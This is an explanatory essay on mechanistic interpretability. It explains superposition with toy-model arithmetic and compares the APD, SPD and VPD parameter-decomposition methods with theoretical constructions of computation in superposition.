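# Whether decomposing a neural network's weights escapes superposition or only moves it

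## Superposition, and why some researchers turned from activations to weights

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the steps by which a trained neural network turns its input into its output. This is harder because many of the network's units serve several functions. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Most attempts to undo superposition decompose the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Some researchers now decompose its weights instead, the numbers fixed by training, and call this parameter decomposition. They disagree about whether this removes superposition or only moves it from the activations to the weights.

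### Features and neurons

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute that number, the network multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights between two layers form a table, the weight matrix, with a row for each receiving neuron and a column for each sending one. A layer of 50 neurons produces a list of 50 activations, which one can picture as an arrow in 50-dimensional space.

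A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they conceded that this was slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, or only properties that humans understand. There is better evidence about how networks represent features, which is often as directions. In word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

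If a feature's direction lies along one neuron's axis, that neuron responds to that feature alone, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known example from image models, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles (orthogonal), so rotating them back recovers everything. In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature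 its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these if it tolerates some interference, which is the unwanted effect of one feature on the output of another because their directions overlap.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show all of this. Its input x is a list of feature values. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer dimensions, the same matrix turned on its side (its transpose, Wᵀ) expands it again, and a bias and a ReLU clean up the result:

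x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b so that the output x̂ matches x. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. The researchers then made the features equally important and each active on only 5% of inputs. The trained network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

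Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two steps apart. When only the first feature is active, at full strength, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero. A negative bias can remove the two false readings of 0.31, but it also weakens the true reading, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. With directions of length about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the active feature reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours read zero. The reading is correct only at full strength, since a feature at half strength would come out as 0.28. The trained networks use a milder version, with a slight negative bias and slightly lengthened directions.

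Errors occur when features are active together. If the directions have length 1 and there is no bias, activating the first and third features together produces the output (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0), in which the absent second feature has the highest value. The arrangement is tolerable because such inputs are rare. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more active features. At 50%, the figure would be 81%, and the pentagon would work poorly.

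The bargain has a simple formula. For a version of the network without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the training loss behaves like

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum is the cost of features that the network fails to represent, and the second is the cost of interference. Keeping two features and dropping three costs 3. A pentagon of unit-length directions costs 7.5, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no other arrangement of five such directions in a plane does better. So a linear network never gains by packing in extra features. Add the ReLU, and on inputs with one active feature the negative overlaps become free. At full strength, and still without a bias, the pentagon's cost falls to 10 × 0.31², a little under 1, which beats the 3 for dropping three features. Superposition pays here because the inputs are sparse and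 because something nonlinear stands downstream to remove most of the interference. How far this carries over to large networks is a separate matter, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear".

### Three kinds of overlap

The pentagon is a case of features overlapping in activations. The network's task is storage, since it takes in five values and returns the same five. People also use "superposition" for two other things, and much of the argument over parameter decomposition depends on distinguishing the three meanings.

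Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons, on inputs of which few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed small networks doing this with the absolute value function, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, built larger constructions by hand. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the same theory, uses a slightly stricter definition, under which the network must also represent the features in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to store a set of yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm of their number, whereas computing new features of that kind takes far more width, at least for the families of tasks that theorists have analysed. Finding many features in a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer performs as many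 computations.

Mechanisms, the parts of a network's computation that it uses on some inputs and not on others, can also overlap in the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) named this "weight superposition" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They reasoned that if features overlap in one layer and again in the next, the connections between the two sets of features have to overlap as well.

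Olah and colleagues reinterpreted the toy model as a set of tiny circuits that each copy one input to one output, all sharing a space with fewer dimensions than there are circuits. Ideally, the table of connections between five inputs and five outputs would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the pentagon's actual table, WᵀW, the off-diagonal entries are 0.31 and −0.81. The researchers call such entries interference weights, meaning real connections in the network that serve no computation it has learned.

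Two computations can share a neuron without overlapping in the weights, because a neuron has many weights and each computation can use different ones. The hope behind parameter decomposition depends on this possibility.

### What dictionaries of activations leave open

The usual response to superposition is to learn a dictionary, which is a list of many more directions than the layer has dimensions, chosen so that a few of them add up to a good approximation of the activations on any one input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) learned dictionaries of up to 34 million directions from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on each token (a word or word fragment). Many directions had a clear meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code, and changing a direction's strength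 changed the model's output in the expected way. But Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the directions captured the model's computations.

Activations are the results of a computation, and a list of results does not determine how the weights produced them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. Dictionaries for two successive layers are not trained to have few connections between them, so the description of how one layer's features produce the next layer's may be dense. Larger dictionaries make this worse because they tend to split features into finer and finer ones. Even if a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, its dictionary can grow without limit, and the list of connections grows with it.

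A related family of methods, which includes transcoders, imitates a layer's behaviour from input to output with a large set of simple functions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that these functions have a different mathematical form from the network's own layers, which makes it hard to trace the resulting explanation back to the weights. As a result, they say, an engineer cannot easily tell which weights to edit to change one behaviour, or predict what the network will do on kinds of input outside the study.

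### Splitting a matrix and removing a piece

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as a single vector in a parameter space with one dimension per weight. Braun and colleagues proposed that each mechanism in the network is also a vector in this space, and that the mechanisms add up to the whole network. In their example, the knowledge that the sky is blue may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that one vector in parameter space holds it. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, but deleting the vector doesn't affect the output on any other input.

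The usual building block is a rank-one matrix, which does the simplest thing a matrix can do: it measures how far its input points in one direction and writes a proportional amount in one other direction. Take the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). It is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

- rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), which reads the direction (1, 1) and writes along (1, 0)
- rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), which reads the direction (1, −1) and writes along (0, 1)

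Given the input (1, −1), the whole matrix returns (0, 2). The piece that reads (1, 1) contributes nothing on this input, since 1 − 1 = 0, so setting it to zero leaves the output unchanged. Setting part of a network to zero to see what changes is called ablation. On the input (1, 1), ablating the same piece changes the output from (4, 0) to (0, 0), so the output depends on that piece for this input.

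The pentagon's matrix W, with its two rows and five columns, splits in the same way into five rank-one pieces, one for each column. Each piece reads one input feature and writes that feature's direction in the plane. When only one feature is active, the other four pieces read exactly zero, so removing them changes nothing. Wᵀ, which maps the plane back to the five outputs, also splits into five pieces, but these read the overlapping directions, so the pieces for the active feature's two neighbours also pick up some of its signal. In the version with lengthened directions, each of these two pieces adds 0.45 to its own output, which the bias cancels. Removing one of them lowers that output to −0.45 before the ReLU, which sets it to zero, so the final output doesn't change.

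Braun and colleagues pointed out that singular value decomposition, the standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, can yield at most two pieces for this matrix, so it cannot find one per feature. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns. Three successive methods, APD, SPD and VPD, use training to search for such pieces.

### Three tests

Whether the weights offer a way out of superposition depends on three tests, each harder to pass than it looks in the pentagon.

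To pass the independence test, the mechanisms must be linearly independent in parameter space, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if there are no more mechanisms than dimensions. Five directions in a plane can't be linearly independent, but W has ten entries, so its parameter space has ten dimensions, and the five pieces are independent there. They are even at right angles, because they occupy different columns. Larger matrices leave more room. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns acts on activations with 1,000 dimensions, but its parameter space has a million. Braun and colleagues, citing earlier theory, hold that a network cannot implement more mechanisms than it has parameters. Linear independence is a weak property, though, since even two arrows one degree apart have it, and they overlap almost completely.

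Another test is whether one can remove each mechanism without disturbing the others. Bushnaq and colleagues ask for a stricter version, in which one can remove the components not needed on a given input in any combination, wholly or partly. The combinations matter because errors can cancel. If one unneeded component adds 0.3 to an output and another subtracts 0.3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 0.3.

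The last test, the discovery test, is whether a method can find the mechanisms without using prior knowledge of them. Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. One could split W into its two rows instead of its five columns, and the pieces would still sum to W, but the network would then need both pieces on almost every input that contains a feature. Preferring the split that uses the fewest pieces per input singles out the columns. Researchers could check this answer in the toy model because they already knew the mechanisms, but they have no such list for a language model.

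Weight decomposition escapes superposition if it passes all three tests, which are independence, removal and discovery. It only moves superposition if overlap among the mechanisms blocks removal or discovery. This can happen even when the independence test is passed, because a network may have enough room in parameter space for every mechanism and still have learned mechanisms that nobody can find or remove individually.

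## The case that decomposing weights escapes superposition

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues, first at Apollo Research and then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that parameter space is large enough for mechanisms that look entangled in the activations to be cleanly separated in the weights. They have developed three training methods to find these mechanisms in the weights.

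### Mechanisms as vectors in parameter space

Braun and colleagues start from the fact that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly makes small changes to the network's whole vector of weights, so everything the network has learned is in that vector. A mechanism should do part of what the full vector does, whereas a vector of zeros does nothing, so they look for vectors that are shorter than the full one and point partly in the same direction.

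Such a vector can have non-zero entries anywhere. A mechanism may use a few weights from each of many neurons, or span several layers or attention heads, which carry information from one word to another in a language model. Researchers who took neurons, heads or layers as their units would cut such a mechanism into pieces and mix each piece with parts of other mechanisms.

The argument only works if a network leaves most of its mechanisms unused on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some weights may read a direction orthogonal to the current activations, so they output zero. Or a ReLU neuron may output zero, so the weights leading out of it have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks are modular in this sense, because otherwise a network could not be divided into separate working parts. They also concede that the argument depends on accepting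 that mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks.

There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements, following the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest one:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights. (This is parameter faithfulness.)
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
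- Simplicity: each component uses as little machinery as possible, meaning few layers and matrices of low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it.

Dropping any of these requirements would allow a useless decomposition. Treating every neuron as a component gives a faithful decomposition, but the description is long and the components are polysemantic. Treating the whole network as one component is also faithful, and every input needs only that component, but it reveals nothing about how the network works.

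### More pieces than rows or columns

A rank-one piece has the form UVᵀ, where V is the direction it reads and U is the direction it writes. If one treats two such pieces as vectors in parameter space, their overlap is the product of two smaller overlaps:

overlap(U₁V₁ᵀ, U₂V₂ᵀ) = (U₁ · U₂)(V₁ · V₂)

Two pieces are at right angles if either their read directions or their write directions are. In the pentagon's matrix W, the five write directions overlap, but each piece reads a different input, so the pieces are still at right angles.

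This is why a matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. Singular value decomposition gives only two pieces for W because its write directions must all be at right angles to one another, and so must its read directions. Parameter decomposition drops that requirement. Braun and colleagues point out that the five write directions are overcomplete in the plane, meaning there are more of them than dimensions, while the five components are not overcomplete in parameter space. That difference is the simplest reason to hope that decomposing weights escapes superposition.

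The product also reduces overlap, though not to zero, when both the read and write directions overlap. If two pieces' read directions overlap by 0.1 and their write directions do too, the pieces overlap by only 0.01 in parameter space.

### APD: attributions and a fixed budget

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It starts with a chosen number of components P₁, P₂ and so on, each as large as the whole network, and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce three losses. The original weights, θ*, stay fixed. The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between those weights and the sum of the components:

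L_faithfulness = MSE(θ*, Σ_c P_c)

For minimality, APD has to estimate which components matter on a given input. An exact answer would require running the network with every possible combination of components removed, which is over a million runs for just 20 components. APD instead runs the original network once and computes gradients, which give the rate at which each output changes as each weight changes. It uses these gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. This estimate is called the component's attribution.

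APD then keeps the k components with the largest attributions, adds them up to get a reduced set of weights κ(x), and runs the network again with those weights. The minimality loss is the difference D between the two outputs:

L_minimality = D( f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x)) )

To lower this loss, training has to move whatever the network needs to process x into the few components APD has kept. In practice the limit k applies across a batch of inputs, so an input with three active features can use more components than an input with one. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also required the internal activations to match those of the original network, because otherwise the components might produce the right output through a different computation.

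The simplicity loss applies to the components in use:

L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l,m |λ_c,l,m|ᵖ

Here s_c(x) is 1 if component c is in use and 0 if not. The λs are the singular values of the component's matrix in layer l, which measure the strengths of the pieces that singular value decomposition splits it into. The exponent p lies between 0 and 1, which penalizes spreading a component over many pieces. With p = 0.5, one singular value of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two singular values of 0.5 give a penalty of 1.41.

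APD has three practical faults. It stores many components, each of which takes as much memory as the original network. The user has to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model uses per input. It also relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes. Where a function has levelled off, its gradient is close to zero, even if removing a whole component would change the output a lot.

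### SPD: learned importances and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three faults with a method they called SPD. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Every SPD subcomponent has rank one and belongs to one matrix, so SPD needs no simplicity loss. A subcomponent of a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. But SPD splits a mechanism that spans several layers or has a rank above one into pieces, which researchers then have to group. In the toy models, they could see which pieces belonged together. VPD, the later method, includes a clustering algorithm to group them.

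SPD replaces attributions with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent wholly or partly should not change the output. If g is 1, the network needs all of it. Measuring g directly would again take too many runs, so SPD trains a very small neural network for each subcomponent to predict it. The predictor's only input is a single number, how far the current activations point along the subcomponent's read direction.

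SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.6 gets a strength between 0.6 and 1, and one with g = 0 gets any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every choice of the r values. There are infinitely many choices, so SPD samples them during training, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that one sample per training step was enough.

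SPD has four losses. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. The stochastic reconstruction loss is the difference between the original output and the output with random masks on every matrix, and it enforces the rule that unneeded subcomponents must be removable. A layerwise version masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The importance-minimality loss pushes the importances down:

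L_importance-minimality = Σ_c |g_c(x)|ᵖ, summed over all matrices

The reconstruction and importance losses oppose each other. Training with only the reconstruction losses could set every g to 1, so that no mask would remove anything, while training with only the importance loss would drive every g to 0. With both, g should stay high only where removing the subcomponent would damage the output. Researchers don't have to choose k, but they still have to choose how heavily to weight each loss.

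Masks are drawn between g and 1, so the predictor sets only a lower limit on each subcomponent's strength, and the reconstruction has to hold at any strength above it. If g itself were the mask, the predictor could tune the exact strength of every subcomponent on every input, and a good match with the original output might come more from the tuning than from the subcomponents. In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on such masks easily gives almost perfect reconstruction, and that this wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation.

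### Why components must be removable in any combination

Sampling masks addresses the serious objection that the components in any decomposition of this kind might be inventions. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example. For each input x in the training data, one could make up a simple component θ_x that produces the network's output on x, and declare it important on x and unimportant everywhere else. This set would always give the right answer using only one component at a time, but it would be a lookup table of the training data, which one could build without examining the network's weights.

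Parameter faithfulness alone doesn't rule out the lookup table. The invented components won't add up to the original weights, but one more component can make up the difference, provided it counts as unimportant on every input. The lookup table then passes if the only test is to remove all the unimportant components at once.

The pentagon gives a version small enough to check by hand. If a further layer passes the two hidden activations on unchanged, its matrix is the identity I. We can invent a component wᵢwᵢᵀ for each of the five features, where wᵢ is the unit vector in the feature's direction. When only feature i is active, at full strength, the layer's input is wᵢ, and component i alone correctly returns wᵢ. The five components add up to 2.5 I, so we add a sixth component, −1.5 I, which supposedly no input needs, to restore the correct total. This set is faithful to the weights, and a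 single rank-one component gives the right answer for each feature. But the layer only copies its two-dimensional input and does nothing separate for the five features.

This decomposition fails when only some of the supposedly unneeded components are removed. If only component i and the sixth component are kept, the layer returns −0.5wᵢ. If only the sixth is removed, it returns 2.5wᵢ. Both results are wrong. To pass the test in every combination, a component that is unimportant on an input must have almost no effect there, and components made up to fit individual inputs generally won't meet that condition.

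Bushnaq and colleagues also conclude that if unneeded components can be removed in any combination, explanations of single inputs can add up to an explanation of the network, which a lookup table cannot provide. Suppose one set of components explains the network's output on one input, and another set explains its output on a second input. The two sets together must then give the right output on both inputs.

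The same reasoning also applies to feature splitting in larger dictionaries of activations. Braun and colleagues argued that components cannot split this way if they must add up to the original weights. The pentagon example shows that this requirement doesn't prevent splitting without the removal test. Under both requirements, the identity layer most naturally decomposes into two subcomponents, because two rank-one pieces are enough to make up the matrix and the network needs both on nearly every input.

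In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting an identity matrix into the toy model. With five features in two dimensions, SPD found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix. With 40 features in ten dimensions, it found 40 and ten. APD did not recover the mechanisms in this type of model. Its minimality loss tests only the combination in which every unselected component is removed, and that is the only combination the invented set passes. APD's sensitivity to settings may also have contributed to the failure.

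### VPD: adversarial masks, a remainder and a penalty on frequent use

Random masks can miss rare faults. Suppose an output goes wrong only when ten particular subcomponents, all with g = 0, are below half strength at the same time. A random mask weakens all ten this much only about once in 1,024 tries, so the fault adds little to the average loss. This mattered when the researchers moved from toy models to language models, where training with random masks alone left some permitted masks whose output was worse than random.

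VPD, the method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore adds a search for bad masks. The masks still have to lie between g and 1, but a second optimiser adjusts the r values to make the output as wrong as possible. The adversarial reconstruction loss is the error that results:

L_adversarial = max over r of D( f(x | W), f(x | W′(r)) )

W′(r) stands for the masked weights. For language models, D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. A full search at every training step would be too slow, so the optimiser carries its masks over between batches and takes three steps to improve them on each batch. VPD also keeps a random reconstruction loss, which masks a random selection of the matrices rather than all of them or one at a time.

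These two losses promote what Bushnaq and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that any set of components containing all the important ones be enough to produce the network's output. The researchers do not require a decomposition to hold up under an unlimited search for exceptions, because interference can create exceptions even in a decomposition they would regard as valid.

The second addition is a remainder for each matrix:

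Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

With Δ included, the parts add up to the original matrix exactly. VPD fixes the causal importance of Δ at zero, so both the random and the adversarial masks can remove any amount of it. Training can therefore no longer leave needed weights in an untested remainder, which is what made the lookup table possible. A further loss, the mean square of Δ's entries, keeps Δ small.

The third addition is needed because a rank-one piece can still combine several simpler mechanisms. Suppose eight mechanisms read different directions V₁ to V₈ but write the same direction U. Their sum is U(V₁ + … + V₈)ᵀ, which also has rank one. If the network uses only one of the eight at a time, the merged piece counts as one important subcomponent whenever any of them is in use, so splitting it would not lower the importance-minimality loss. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction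 in which layers 21 neurons wide hold 64 such circuits in groups of eight. Without a further penalty, VPD's training loss would not favor separating the members of a group. They also saw signs of the problem in some real decompositions, where a single subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activations pointed along its read direction or against it.

VPD discourages such mergers by charging more for subcomponents that the network uses often:

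L_frequency = average over positions of Σ_c |g_c|ᵖ log₂(1 + n_c)

Here n_c is the sum of |g_c|ᵖ over the whole batch, which is roughly the number of text positions where the network needs subcomponent c. Suppose a merged subcomponent is fully important at 15 positions. Its penalty before averaging is 15 × log₂ 16 = 60. If training splits it into two pieces, one fully important at seven of those positions and the other at the remaining eight, their penalties are 21 and about 25, or about 46 in total. The importance-minimality loss, which VPD keeps from SPD, is 15 either way.

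Bushnaq and colleagues give an argument from description length for the logarithm, but they say they chose it largely because it worked and aren't confident that it is the best choice. They also say that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Without such a measure, the case that decomposition escapes superposition is incomplete, because the removal test can show that a component is separate from the others without showing that it holds only one mechanism.

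VPD also predicts causal importance differently, using a single transformer (the type of network used in language models) that receives the activations from every layer of the model under study. For a four-layer model with 768 dimensions, the predictor had eight layers and 2,048 dimensions. The predictor sets importances and does not compute the output, but the masks' independence from it matters more when it is this powerful.

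### Recovering the columns of W

The researchers tested both APD and SPD on the toy model of superposition, where they take the true mechanisms to be the rank-one matrices that each contain a single column of W.

The researchers used two scores to compare the components with these columns. They paired each column of W with the corresponding column of whichever component was closest in direction. The direction score is the average cosine of the angle between paired columns, and the length score is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect match gives 1 on both.

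| Toy model | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than four degrees, so APD found the directions well, but its columns were about 11% too short in the smaller model and 6% too short in the larger one. Braun and colleagues call this shrinkage and suspect that it came from a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses, made worse by interference between the features. Since the components still added up to W, the missing length had to be in other components, so the separation was incomplete. SPD has no penalty on the size of its subcomponents, and its lengths came within about 1% of the true ones. In the models with an inserted identity matrix, SPD's direction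 score for W was again 1.000, and its length scores were 0.992 and 1.031.

The scores compare only one column of each component, so a single component equal to the whole of W would score 1 on both without separating anything. For APD, the evidence of separation comes from plots of the components, each of which mostly contains one column. SPD's scores are more informative because its subcomponents are rank-one matrices. All the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line, and no two of the pentagon's directions do, so a single subcomponent can match only one of them. The plots are consistent with this. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents, and it used five, leaving the other 15 close to zero.

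Braun and colleagues describe APD as very brittle in the smaller model. To get their result there, they had to compute attributions on the network rebuilt from the components instead of on the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. More generally, APD often needed extensive tuning and found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD needed less tuning than APD and gave the same answer from different random starting points.

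This matters for the discovery test, because nobody can tune the settings towards an answer they don't already know. SPD comes closer to passing, because it determined automatically how many pieces to use. Braun and colleagues also give a reason to expect improvement with size. They attribute much of APD's brittleness to the heavy interference in a two-dimensional space, and they had less trouble with larger toy models.

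### Each weight serves one feature

The toy model is an easy case in one important respect, because each feature has its own input. Several features can be active at once, but feature c is always the c-th input, and only the weights in column c of W multiply it. Each of the ten weights therefore belongs to exactly one mechanism. The same holds where the network uses Wᵀ to produce its output, since each row of Wᵀ feeds only one output.

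So the five mechanisms overlap in the activations but not in the weights. SPD's success shows that superposition in the activations doesn't force mechanisms to overlap in the weights, and that training can find the separate mechanisms when they exist. It doesn't show that a method can separate mechanisms that share weights, because none of these five do.

The network also does little computation because its task is storage. Braun and colleagues designed the compressed computation task to test a network that has to compute more functions than it has neurons, but researchers dispute whether the trained network computes in superposition.

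In the middle of a larger network, earlier layers have already packed features into overlapping directions instead of giving each its own input, so a matrix there has to read overlapping directions as well as write them. The product of the read and write overlaps, which was zero for the pentagon, can then be nonzero. If two mechanisms read directions that overlap by 0.31 and write directions that overlap by 0.31, their weights overlap by about 0.10, and each responds to some of the other's input.

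## The case that overlap returns among the mechanisms

In the toy models that SPD solved, each weight belonged to one feature. This is harder in a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, because several functions must share each neuron. Functions that share a neuron could still use different weights, but in the constructions theorists have worked out in detail, they also share weights or read overlapping directions. If trained networks do the same, researchers who decompose weights to avoid the overlap in activations will still face overlap.

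### Every AND of a thousand features

Hänni and Mendel consider m yes-or-no features, at most s of which are on at once, and study how one layer can compute the AND of every pair. The AND of two features is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

The construction connects each neuron to a small random set of inputs with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron therefore activates only when at least two of its inputs are on, and its output doesn't show which ones. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

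Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, and each neuron is connected to each feature with a probability of 5%. Each neuron then reads about 50 features, and about 25 neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2. If only those two features are on, all 25 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If features 1 and 3 are on and feature 2 is off, the average should be 0, but about 5% of the 25 neurons also read feature 3 and output 1, which adds noise of about 0.05. If features 1 and 2 are both off and two other features are on, a neuron wrongly outputs 1 only if it reads both of the others, so the noise is about 0.0025.

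The noise stays small because few features are on and each neuron reads few features, so most of the neurons in any average are undisturbed. The figure of 0.05 is only typical, and with sets of 25 neurons, chance will make some pairs much noisier. Hänni and Mendel therefore make the sets larger as the number of features grows. With d neurons, they set the connection probability to log² m / √d, which gives each pair about log⁴ m neurons and keeps the error to the order of s² log² m / √d. For a fixed accuracy, the number of neurons then needs to grow only as a power of log m. They stress that their results are asymptotic, and the logarithms are not small in practice. With 10,000 features, log⁴ m is about 7,200 neurons per pair.

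In the example with 10,000 neurons, each neuron uses about 50 weights to compute ANDs for about 1,250 pairs, so each weight takes part in about 50 ANDs. Suppose we want one component per AND. If each component contains the full value of every weight its AND uses, the components add up to about 50 times the original matrix. Dividing each weight equally among its ANDs corrects the sum, but then no component works alone, because 1/50 + 1/50 is far too little to overcome the bias of −1.

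The input matrix does split cleanly into one column per feature. As with the pentagon's W, one can remove the columns of absent features in any combination. But each column only carries one feature to its neurons. An AND arises when the ReLU acts on the sum of two columns, so none of the 1,000 components computes an AND. A decomposition could pass the removal test on this matrix and still have no component for any of the functions the layer computes.

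### Features that arrive already overlapping

When features arrive as overlapping directions, as they usually do in the middle of a network, Hänni and Mendel estimate each feature from its direction and build this estimation into the input weights. Each weight then becomes a sum of contributions from all the features its neuron reads, and the matrix no longer has a column for each feature. The matrix still splits into one rank-one piece per feature, but each piece now picks up some signal even when its own feature is off.

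With inputs of this kind, a single layer needs on the order of √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors build up when many such layers follow one another, so Hänni and Mendel insert extra layers that reduce the noise. This raises the required width to about m^(2/3). A network with d neurons per layer can therefore process about d^1.5 features at each step, compared with about d² for a single layer.

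Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how much error comes from just reading the stored features. In their model, every AND has its own output neuron, so the only noise comes from overlap between the features' directions. If k of the m features are on and their directions are random in d dimensions, each reading is off by about √(k/d), or 0.1 for ten active features in 1,000 dimensions. For all the pairwise ANDs to come out right, d has to exceed a multiple of k log m. When k is very small compared with m, the multiple is between 2 and 16, depending on the neurons' thresholds and the standard of reliability required. Li and colleagues also found that errors come in bunches, since every AND that involves a feature relies on the same reading of it.

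Reading overlapping features once takes few resources, because the requirement grows only logarithmically. A network needs more when it has to write its results back into a space shared by many features and compute with them again.

### Whole circuits in one network

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from single ANDs to entire small networks. They concluded that one large network needs about k × T × n parameters, ignoring logarithms, to store T small networks with n parameters each, if only k of them receive an input at any one time. The number of small networks that fit therefore grows with the large network's parameter count, whereas without computation in superposition it would grow only with the number of neurons.

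The construction gives each small network its own random set of directions in the residual stream, the running list of activations that successive layers read from and add to. It also assigns each small neuron to several large ones, chosen at random, and recovers the small neuron's value by averaging them. This produces noise in two places:

- On the way in, the directions of different small networks overlap, so an idle network receives a little of the active networks' input.
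- On the way out, two active networks may share a large neuron, which then has the wrong value for both. Averaging over several neurons keeps this error small.

Bushnaq and Mendel found that the noise on the way in sets the limit on capacity.

Their calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, because the noise grows too fast from one layer to the next. Bushnaq later traced the mistake to the output matrix. They had built it by adding up one piece per small network, each writing that network's result back into the residual stream, which he now considers a very noisy operation. He still expects the input matrices of trained networks to be sums of components for different circuits, but mostly not the output matrices. This matters because parameter decomposition can recover one component per circuit only from a matrix that is such a sum.

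Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected version in 2025 as *Circuits in Superposition 2*. It drops the residual stream, so each layer has only one weight matrix:

W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

Here w_t is the weight matrix of small circuit t. U_t recovers the circuit's activations from the large layer by averaging, and E_t copies the results to the circuit's assigned neurons in the next layer. The large network's weight matrix is still a sum with one term per circuit. Linsefors and Bushnaq assign the neurons so that any two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron in the large network. Any two circuits therefore interfere very little, but each circuit interferes slightly with many others.

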